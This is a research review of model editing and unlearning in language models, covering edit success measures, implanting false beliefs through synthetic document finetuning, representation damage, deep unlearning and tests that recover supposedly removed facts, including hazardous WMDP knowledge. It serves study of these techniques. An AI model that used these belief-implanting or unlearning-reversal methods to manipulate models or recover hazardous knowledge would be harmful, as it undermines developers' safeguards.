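They tried four editing methods on three models with up to 6 billion parameters, using 2,000 CounterFact edits per model. They also built HierarchyData, a dataset of 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain supplies a specific fact ("a British Shorthair is a kind of cat") and an abstract one ("a cat is a kind of animal"), for 198 facts in total. The table gives the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness for GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in that order.

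| Method | CounterFact | HierarchyData |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.48, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.89, 0.86, 0.45 |
| LoRA | 0.24, 0.32, 0.20 | 0.89, 0.86, 0.76 |
| ROME | 0.29, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.08 |
| MEMIT | 0.64, 0.49, 0.08 | 0.58, 0.38, −0.02 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except those for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J with HierarchyData, but some of the significant ones are tiny. ROME's 0.06 on GPT-J means that perplexingness accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in how well the edits worked. The largest correlations are hard to interpret because edits that did nothing would give a correlation of exactly 1, so the high figures for fine-tuning and LoRA may partly reflect edits that barely changed the model.

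The new abstract facts had higher perplexity than the new specific ones in all three models. Ge and colleagues conclude that abstract facts are also harder to edit, but this held in only 3 of the 12 combinations of method and model, namely MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT-2 XL. It did not hold for fine-tuning, LoRA or any method on GPT-J. The researchers describe a one-sided test of whether specific facts are easier to edit. If that is what they ran, the p-values above 0.95 in five other combinations mean that abstract facts were significantly easier to edit there.

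A bigger problem is that perplexingness measures surprise, which can occur without any conflict. If a model knows nothing about a person, a new sport has a perplexingness of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ when three sports are equally likely, and a new birthday has $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$, although neither contradicts anything. Every edit in HierarchyData uses the same relation, "is a kind of", but CounterFact mixes relations with few and many possible answers, so its correlations may partly reflect the number of possible answers. They do support the earlier suggestion that an edit is harder when the new object starts with a low probability, because the edit has to raise that probability by more, though the effect seems to be small for ROME.

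Ge and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the probability a model gave the old object and the success of the edit. If other facts kept the old answer in place, the answers a model was most sure of should have been the hardest to replace, at least on the prompt used for the edit.

### Training on documents from a false world

A model can give the new answer to the prompt used for an edit but abandon that answer when someone argues with it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether this happens with facts taught through synthetic document finetuning. The researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false fact was true. A language model then produced 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter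 Llama 3.3 model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers compared the result with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 system prompts written to persuade the model. They used "belief" to describe how closely an implanted fact works like one learned in the original training, and measured its depth in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. For example, a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model still treats the fact as true when it has to criticise a text containing it or debate it with another model over four turns. The third measure is whether the model represents the implanted fact internally like a true statement, which the researchers tested with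 classifiers trained on the model's activations.

They implanted 24 false facts from four classes:

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports |
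| Subtle technical claims | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious claims | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Training instilled plausible facts much better than implausible ones. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false version accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. The more plausible facts usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while results for egregious facts kept improving with more. Egregious facts also benefited more from varied documents. In one case, the model's answers matched an egregious fact 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious facts.

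Models applied some implausible facts in one setting but not in another. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

The strictest test used a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Slocum and colleagues trained it in the same way on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones and tested them on facts the classifiers hadn't been trained on. The classifiers detected none of the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and only two of the five dated before. They detected most of the other false facts. But the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have picked up on that, so the result doesn't prove that the model "disbelieved" those facts.

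AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, and adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often stopped asserting the false fact when challenged. The comparison with AlphaEdit is weak evidence about facts such as birthdays. AlphaEdit replaces one object with another, so the researchers had to cut each story into single sentences, such as one giving the exact margin of a vote in Kansas. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and long ones produced a muddled key. Training on documents also used about 20 million tokens per fact.

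Other work has found narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' answers to direct questions but not their behaviour in downstream tasks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used similar documents to train models to accept facts supplied in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an untrained model, but the models stopped accepting the facts when users pushed back over several turns. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on synthetic documents might only be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this, since a model told to *pretend* that a fact was true did much worse once they asked it to scrutinise its answers.

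The four classes differ in frequency as well as plausibility. The inverse square law appears in many textbooks, while one golfer's career decision appears in a limited number of news stories, so frequency could explain much of the pattern. Events after the end of the training data are the closest to arbitrary facts, because there is no old answer to overwrite and little else that rules the new one out. They were also the hardest to tell apart from real knowledge.

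### Do firmly held answers move less?

A smaller study appears to contradict this. *What happens when you train models on false facts* implanted three egregiously false facts in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used a classifier to rate how true the models represented various statements to be. The ratings of related statements changed more when they started close to 0 or 1 than when they started near the middle. The post concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable.

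But a statement that starts near zero has more room to rise, and a larger rise doesn't mean a higher final rating. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rating for a set of false baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the rating for a more plausible claim, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between ratings for plainly true and plainly false statements, so some of the change in very high or very low ratings may have had nothing to do with the implanted fact.

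### Damage to the surrounding pattern

A new fact that fits badly may also damage the facts around it. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a small transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations connect an entity to its neighbours up to four places away in either direction. The order of a ring is arbitrary, but once a model has learned it, all the facts about that ring follow.

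This design avoids several common confounds. Every relation has the same 2,048 possible objects and one correct object per subject, and the training text came from random walks that chose evenly among the available relations. The edits differ in how far the new answer lies from the old one on the ring.

Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each ring. It also answered questions about relations that the researchers had held out of training but that followed from others. For example, it could say who stands two places to the left when the training text had only shown who stands two places to the right. The model's internal vectors for the entities also formed a ring when plotted.

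They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour, between one and four places away from the true one. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distance between every pair of entity vectors before and after the edit and put these distances in two tables, $D_{\text{before}}$ and $D_{\text{after}}$:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

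where $\lVert D \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Distance between old and new answer | Accuracy lost on other facts | Distortion, compared with one place |
|---|---|---|
| One place | About 2 points | 1 |
| Two places | About 67 points | About 12 times as much |
| Three or four places | 75 to 77 points | About 15 times as much |

Nishi and colleagues call this collapse "representation shattering". The damage jumps when the distance increases from one place to two, then levels off, although the far side of the ring is 1,024 places away. An edit that moves an entity's neighbour by only three places can therefore destroy most of what the model knew about all three rings.

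Edits that fit the true pattern also damaged the model. When the researchers used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly, the corrections put the ring in order, but accuracy still fell by about 22 points on average, more than ten times the loss from a false answer one place away. The damage may depend on how far the new answer is from the one the model currently gives, whether or not the new answer is true. Among these corrections, the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the distortion causes the loss, but they don't claim to have proved it.

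The effect also appeared in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, which represents the months of the year as a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers wrong by one, two or three months. Larger errors distorted the ring more and gradually lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test.

A person's birthday isn't part of the calendar's structure in this way. Moving a stranger's birthday from March to September changes the date that goes with the name but not the order of the months, so it would probably do much less of this kind of damage. However, Nishi and colleagues did not edit unrelated facts in the same model, so they can't show that editing structured facts does more damage than editing arbitrary ones. ROME also affects other subjects with similar keys, whether or not their facts belong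 to a pattern.

### What should a model say after an edit?

Scoring an edit requires knowing which other answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unclear. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on an answer.

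Suppose we edit a model to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. The edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Even simple changes can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible homes and little reason to prefer one.

The more central a fact is, the harder it is to decide what else should change when it is edited. If the Moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese home and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues would like to test editing methods on such extreme cases, since a method that can change a model's most basic assumptions can presumably change anything, but nobody can specify the correct answers for such a test.

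The right response to an edit also depends on what else the model has learned, because two rational people with different background knowledge can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or supporting evidence. Developers want a model to accept such a statement as a correction from them but resist it from an untrustworthy user, and the usual edit format doesn't distinguish the two cases.

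A model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It is trained on text by millions of people and might reproduce different writers' views in different contexts, which would make it unclear whose view an edit changes. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* similarly describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies that are hard to check.

Most of these difficulties disappear for an arbitrary fact. A new birthday changes a stranger's age and star sign and very little else. But if the new fact is that James plays baseball, an evaluator has to decide whether he has left the Lakers or the Lakers are now a baseball team, and a model that gives the other answer is marked wrong. Structured facts can therefore look harder to edit because of which answers the evaluator chose to count as correct. Slocum and colleagues partly avoid this by describing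 the false world in detail, including whether the length of the year changes under inverse cube gravity.

Hase and colleagues got round the problem by building a world where the right answers can be calculated. They took 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, made some of them depend on others, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on text about them. In this world, where people studied affects what they probably do for a living. For a person $s$, an ideal learner works out the probability of each occupation $o$ by averaging over the places $u$ where the person might have studied:

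$$P(o \mid s) = \sum_u P(o \mid u)\, P(u \mid s)$$

The researchers then changed facts using a very small LoRA update. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edit prompt. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed a woman's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that second change. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better. Consequences like this also matter when removing facts.

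Their ideal learner also gives a standard for how much a fact *should* resist. It counts how often it has seen each object with a subject, after starting every object at one. If there are $N$ possible objects and the learner has seen the old one $c$ times, the number $n$ of sightings of the new object that brings its probability to 95% satisfies

$$\frac{1+n}{N+c+n} \geq 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq 19(N+c) - 20$$

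If there are three possible sports, a learner that has seen an athlete's sport once needs 56 sightings of a new answer to overturn it, and one that has seen it 10,000 times needs about 190,000. A birthday seen once takes about 6,900, but nearly all of that comes from the choice to start each of the 365 dates with a count of one. The effect of $c$, the number of earlier sightings, is harder to dismiss as a product of the setup, because evidence for the old answer should make a rational learner slower to change. Some of the resistance of well-documented facts is therefore appropriate.

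### Are arbitrary facts the easier case?

When changing one fact at a time, how well the new fact fits what the model already knows probably matters. The best evidence is the ring experiment, where damage rose sharply with the distance of the edit even though the number of possible answers stayed the same. The synthetic documents also support this, since the false facts that lasted and looked most like real knowledge were those that conflicted least with what the model already knew.

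This only partly reverses the original claim. None of these experiments edited an arbitrary fact and a structured one that were equally common in training, so frequency could still explain some of the advantage. Large batches may also favour relations with few possible answers, as the results in *Behemoth* suggested. The evidence here also concerns inserting a new answer, and deleting an old one is a separate problem. However, the commonsense relations in *GONE* were hard to unlearn, which suggests that support from other facts may hinder deletion too.

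## Can a fact be removed if it follows from other facts?

Deleting a fact that follows from others does little good unless some of the others are deleted too. Suppose a model has learned that Ann is Bob's mother, that Carl is Bob's brother and that Ann is Carl's mother. If a developer deletes only the third fact, anyone can infer it from the other two. The inference could be wrong, since Bob and Carl might be half-brothers who share a father, but if one pair of brothers in ten had different mothers, it would still be right nine times in ten. If the developer instead deletes a stranger's birthday, nothing else in the model narrows down the 365 possible dates.

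After a fact is removed, the model may still infer it from other facts, or a person may get those facts from the model and infer it themselves. Editing experiments give some evidence on whether models make such inferences, because a model that infers an answer from other facts should change its answer when those facts change.

### Do the consequences change with the fact?

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* tested this in 2023 with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits. Half add recent facts from Wikidata, and half replace a true fact with a false one. The false edits are split equally between random entities and entities whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. Each edit comes with an average of about 19 to 27 questions about facts within two steps of the edit. The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model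 could answer before the edit.

The questions fall into six types. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling and shows the scores for false edits made with ROME to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the question tests | Example | Random entities | Popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 54.3% | 22.0% |
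| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 35.5% | 37.4% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 49.5% | 16.2% |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 96.0% | 100% |
| Other correct objects | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | 17.8% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is unchanged | 38.9% | 20.6% |

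The edits carried over to other names for the subject but often not to facts that followed from them. They carried over to logical consequences much less often for popular entities than for random ones, and the gap was even wider in GPT-J, at 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. The average over all six tests doesn't show this difference, because it is about 49% for both groups. However, that average includes the test of other correct objects, which has less than one question per edit. Without that test, the averages are 55% for random entities and 39% for popular ones.

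The researchers attribute the gap to an edit's "severity", the number of other facts it should change. For instance, moving Rome to France would also change the Colosseum's country. But having more consequences doesn't by itself explain why the model gets a smaller *share* of them right. Perhaps a model is more likely to have memorised the consequences separately when the subject is famous, as *Behemoth*'s small model seems to have done with its nested facts. The two groups also differ in their mix of relations, and before editing, the Llama model could answer 87% of the questions about popular entities but only 49% of those about random ones.

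These scores are too pessimistic for someone trying to delete a fact, because they count every wrong answer as a failed edit, when only the old answer would be a leak after a deletion. The researchers examined 200 wrong answers from the Llama model after ROME edits. Only 20.5% were the old answer, 45% were something like "unknown", and the rest were a different wrong answer or unrelated text.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better, averaging above 80% for both groups. This shows that the model could draw many of the inferences when given the new fact. Prompting doesn't help with deletion, because the old fact stays in the weights.

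### Asking the question backwards

Even an arbitrary fact has one close dependant, the same fact read in the other direction. Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark, BAKE, to test whether edits have the same problem. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The model is then asked for the capital of England, and the edit succeeds in this direction if "Paris" is now more probable than "London".

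BAKE sorts relations into one-to-one, one-to-many, many-to-one and many-to-many. "Developed" is one-to-many, because Apple developed several products but each product has one developer, while "written by" is many-to-one, because Shakespeare wrote many plays. The reversed question has a single answer in the first two classes, so the researchers asked it both as an open question and as a yes-or-no question. In the other two they asked only the yes-or-no version, since "William Shakespeare has written" has many correct endings. They report results for each pair of classes, not for the four separately. These are the figures for Llama 2 7B, including methods added in a later version of the paper:

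| Method | One-to-one and one-to-many: edit prompt | Reversed, open question | Reversed, yes or no | Many-to-one and many-to-many: edit prompt | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4% | 0.3% | 41.1% | 97.6% | 43.1% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% | 97.3% | 38.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.1% | 0.8% | 37.6% | 99.0% | 41.2% |
| IKE (new fact in the prompt) | 96.3% | 45.8% | 76.5% | 97.0% | 70.0% |

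The class of relation made little difference. ROME did slightly better on the second pair of classes in Llama 2 but worse in GPT-J (34.1% against 28.6%). The direction of the question mattered far more. ROME's algebra suggests this is because the edit changes what a layer returns for the key that represents Paris, and a question that begins with England produces a different key.

The test is hard, though, because the model has to reverse the new fact and also stop naming London as the capital of England, a very well-known fact that the edit never mentioned. BAKE asks about the new object, England, whereas detecting a leak would require asking for the capital of France and checking whether the model still answers "Paris". The results suggest that models store the two directions at least partly separately, which makes that answer likely.

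For birthdays, this kind of leak is small. "Who was born on 4 March?" has many correct answers, so a model is unlikely to name the stranger. The benchmark by Dahal and colleagues tests deletion with reversed questions and with chains of facts, such as a film's director and the director's country. But it applies strict scoring to these only for Wikidata facts, because everyday knowledge is too ambiguous for a reversed question to have one right answer.

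### Which facts have to go?

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set out what it would take to remove a fact along with the means of deducing it. Let $K$ be the set of facts in the model and $R$ a set of rules, such as "if Bob's mother is Ann and Carl's brother is Bob, then Ann's child is Carl". The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything in $K$ plus everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as one likes. A method that removes the set $U$ has *deeply* unlearned a target fact $k$ if

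$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

The removal set is minimal if it achieves this and no smaller part of it would.

In the family example, write $t$ for "Ann is Carl's mother", $a$ for "Ann is Bob's mother" and $b$ for "Carl is Bob's brother". The outcomes are:

- Removing $\{t\}$ fails, because $a$ and $b$ together give $t$ back.
- Removing $\{t, a\}$ works, and so does removing $\{t, b\}$. Both sets are minimal.
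- Removing $\{t, a, b\}$ works too, but it gives up one fact more than necessary.

So there can be several minimal sets, and their sizes can differ. Suppose the model has also stored "Bob is Carl's brother" as a separate fact, $b'$. Then $\{t, b, b'\}$ is minimal, since putting back any one of the three restores the target, but $\{t, a\}$ is also minimal and has only two facts.

The sets grow with the number of routes to the target. If there are $n$ routes of two facts each, with no fact in common, we have to remove at least $n + 1$ facts, and there are $2^n$ ways to choose them. If a supporting fact we remove also follows from other facts, we have to remove a fact from each of its routes too. Wu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that repeats the search for each fact it removes. For more than half the facts in their data, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, and removing one target could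 require removing more than ten facts.

### How much other knowledge was lost?

The data describe 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules about families. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. They measured recall, the share of a minimal set that a method removed, using whichever minimal set gave the highest recall. The table gives the share of all other facts that remained once recall reached at least 80%.

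| Method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model. Who's Harry Potter also trains a copy further on the target, but then lowers the probability of the words that this copy makes more likely.

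In the best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2, removing one relationship still erased 23% of the other facts, about 160 out of 700. When gradient ascent removed only the target, little else was lost.

Deep unlearning may be possible with a smaller loss of other facts than these figures show. The methods were trained only on the target fact, with no information about which supporting facts to remove, so they removed supporting facts only by accident, by damaging everything nearby. A method that removed exactly the ten or so facts in a minimal set would lose less than 2% of the data.

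In another respect, the figures overstate the methods' success, because a recall of 80% may still leave the target deducible. If two facts in a minimal set of ten survive, the target still follows from the remaining facts, unless the method happens to have broken some other link in the deduction. In the three-fact family, a method that deletes only the target already has a recall of 50%.

Biographical facts survived better than family relationships. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, the models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because the family questions had the same form as the target ("Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?") and their answers came from the same short list of words. Arbitrary facts may also be less vulnerable when other facts are deleted, since no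 rule in the data leads to a person's job, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### Real facts and weaker clues

Rules about family relationships almost always hold, but most real inferences are less certain. If the fact of who runs a company is removed from a model, the model may still contain reports that one person chairs its meetings and signs its decisions. No single report proves that this person runs the company, but together they suggest it. Whether a fact follows from others is therefore a matter of degree.

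Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore replaced the rules with a judge. They took 200 facts that each of two models knew, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from a large database built on Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they questioned the model about related facts and collected those it still held with reasonable confidence, in chains of up to three steps. A separate language model then rated from 0 to 5 how well the target could be inferred from this collection alone. If $f$ is the rating, the effectiveness of unlearning is its relative fall:

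$$\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}$$

In most combinations of model and method, effectiveness was at least 20% lower by this measure than when the researchers checked only the target fact. One model had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge could infer the deleted fact from these.

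Some of the percentage drops exaggerate the problem because the methods were barely effective to begin with. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. Comparing effectiveness with damage is more useful. Among the runs that left at least 80% of answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the highest effectiveness was 0.585. One run reached 0.941, but it changed about 39% of the answers about neighbouring facts. Methods that protect neighbouring facts also tend to protect the facts from which the target can be deduced.

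The judge's rating measures what a capable outsider could work out after asking the right questions. Wei and colleagues found those questions by looking up facts connected to the target in the database. An attacker who didn't already have a good idea of the answer would have a harder time finding the right questions. But the database is incomplete, so the search will have missed some ways to infer the target.

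### Cutting the cheapest links

If a developer can find the supporting facts, the remaining problem is to remove as few of them as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat this as a minimum cut. They draw the supporting facts as links in a network that runs from the target's subject to its object, and look for the cheapest set of links whose removal leaves no path between the two. The cost of a link is the model's confidence in that fact, $u(t)$:

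$$C^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{C\ \text{cuts every path}} \; \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

If the model is 95% confident that Ann is Bob's mother and 70% confident that Carl is Bob's brother, the method removes the fact about Carl along with the target. It finds the paths by querying the model about each entity in turn. It also uses a tool that reads possible related names from the model's internal activations. This tool raised the number of usable paths by 66% in one model and 18% in the other.

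The researchers tested this on relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books, with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, they removed the 100 facts with the most supporting paths. The table shows results for NPO with an added retain loss. "Support removed" is 100% if every supporting path contains a fact the model now gets wrong. A path counts partially if the model still gets every fact on it right but is less confident in the weakest one.

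| Facts removed | Qwen: support removed | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: support removed | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 55.5% | 94.8% | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 94.7% | 61.3% | 99.9% | 19.6% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 88.3% | 89.1% | 58.3% | 84.4% |

On Qwen, the cut removed most of the support with only a small extra loss. On Gemma, it left about two-fifths of the support in place, probably in part because the search missed many paths. The search found 1,376 usable paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference network that the researchers built from the books. The method also did worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average support removed by five unlearning methods fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200.

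The first row of the table shows that removing only the targets with plain gradient ascent destroyed 80% of the support on Qwen. Some of the 100 targets probably supported one another, since they all came from the most densely connected part of one story, and unlearning also damages nearby facts. But when Wang and colleagues used LoRA with gradient ascent instead of training all the weights, removing the targets destroyed only 11% of the support, and with NPO the model's confidence in some supporting facts increased. How much deleting a fact affects its supports therefore depends on the unlearning method as well as on the fact.

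A minimum cut works for inferences that run in a chain from subject to object. It would be less suited to a case like the company's chief executive, where many weak clues point to the same answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks with multi-step inferences also use mainly chain-shaped questions, and it adds other logical forms.

### Choosing what else to give up

A developer who wants to delete an arbitrary fact, such as the stranger's birthday, has to cover its rewordings and perhaps its reversal, but does not have to remove any other fact. If the fact can be deduced from others, the developer must also choose which supporting facts to remove, and neither logic nor the unlearning method determines that choice.

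In the family example, suppose Carl has asked a company to delete the identity of his mother. The company can remove either the fact that Ann is Bob's mother or the fact that Bob is Carl's brother. Both are also facts about Bob, who hasn't asked for a deletion and may want the model to get them right. The minimum cut removes the one to which the model assigns less confidence. That's a reasonable way to limit the damage, but confidence is a poor measure of a fact's value. Models tend to assign less confidence to facts that were rare in their training data, so the rule will often keep common knowledge and remove rare knowledge that is harder to find elsewhere. In hazardous subjects, the supporting facts may be ordinary science that people want the model to keep.

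A model can meet the strict definition of unlearning and still infer the answer from other facts, as with LeBron James's sport. A developer who needs the answer to be unavailable therefore also has to remove facts that were not in the original request.

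## How can anyone check that a fact is gone?

A wrong answer from an unlearned model is weak evidence that the fact is gone. The model can stop generating the right answer while still giving it a high probability, and rewording the question or training the model further often brings the answer back. A useful test has to distinguish between a fact that was removed from the weights and one that the model still stores but no longer outputs.

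### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine training one model in a world where the answer is 1948 and another in a world where it is 1949, then making both unlearn the fact. If the fact is gone, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if

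$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, here the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer. The weights can still vary from run to run, because training involves chance, but the variation must not depend on the answer.

This standard applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A perfectly unlearned model could still infer LeBron James's sport from his team, so it would fail the standard. A stranger's birthday is practically impossible to guess, so the standard and the strict definition of unlearning give the same result.

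Nobody can measure $I$ directly for a large model, since that would mean training it many times with different answers. But anyone who extracts answers from the weights puts a lower limit on it. If they pick the right one of $N$ equally likely answers with probability $a$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$I \;\geq\; \log_2 N - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. On questions with four options, an accuracy of 64% means that the weights hold at least 0.48 bits per question, out of a possible two. An accuracy of 25% gives a lower limit of zero, which is compatible with the fact being absent and equally with someone else finding it by a better method. So extraction can prove that a fact is present, but a failed extraction can't prove that it's absent.

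### Retraining on some facts to recover others

To estimate what the weights still hold, Deeb and Roger randomly split a set of facts the model knows into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on $T$ alone and then test it on $V$. If an unlearning method suppresses all the facts in a similar way, reversing the suppression for $T$ may also reverse it for $V$.

This works only if nobody could guess one of the facts from the others. In the example of Ann, Bob and Carl, retraining on the two supporting facts would teach the model who Carl's mother probably is, even if unlearning had removed that fact completely. With independent facts, $T$ contains no answers to $V$, so whatever the model recovers must already have been in its weights. Older tests retrained a model on the removed facts and measured how quickly it relearned them. But any model can learn a fact from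 seeing it, so it's hard to say what speed would suggest that the fact was still there.

The researchers used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them | How the researchers kept them independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975 | Original training | Chose separate events and split them at random |
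| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects | Original training | Sorted the subjects into ten categories and split by category |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions testing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity | Original training | Removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | Drew every year at random |

The filter used to make the hazardous questions independent cut them from 3,260 to 785, but most of the questions it removed were not really duplicates.

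Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. In each run, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on one wording. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on every wrong option. In the main results, they limited each method to a strength that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. They then calculated

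$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the three datasets from the original training. On Years, retraining brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, the level of guessing.

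The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing. If the original model scored 68% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 37% by guessing. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 60%, which corresponds to roughly four-fifths of the original knowledge after correcting for chance.

### Why did the birthdays stay gone?

The invented birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays and got at most 31.2% accuracy.

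That control figure is above 25% probably because it is the best of 36 results. They tried six learning rates and tested the model after each of six passes through the data. With 157 questions, the best of 36 independent rounds of random guessing would average about 32%. So if the original model answered nearly all the birthday questions correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no information would get.

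Being arbitrary does not in itself make a fact easy to remove, since RMU failed to remove the birthdays at all. The comparison with Years also counts against arbitrary facts being easier to remove. Both datasets ask for a year and give four options, and the date of a historical event is often nearly as hard to work out as a birthday. Yet the event dates came back and the birthdays mostly didn't. The clearest difference is that the model learned the event dates in its original training and the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, though the event dates were also more frequent and better connected to other facts.

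Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that models forget older knowledge more slowly than similar kinds of fact added by fine-tuning, which supports this idea. It compared real landmarks with fictitious ones, and real faces with synthetic ones, although a real landmark still has more connections than an invented one. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned facts, and editing methods on facts from the original training.

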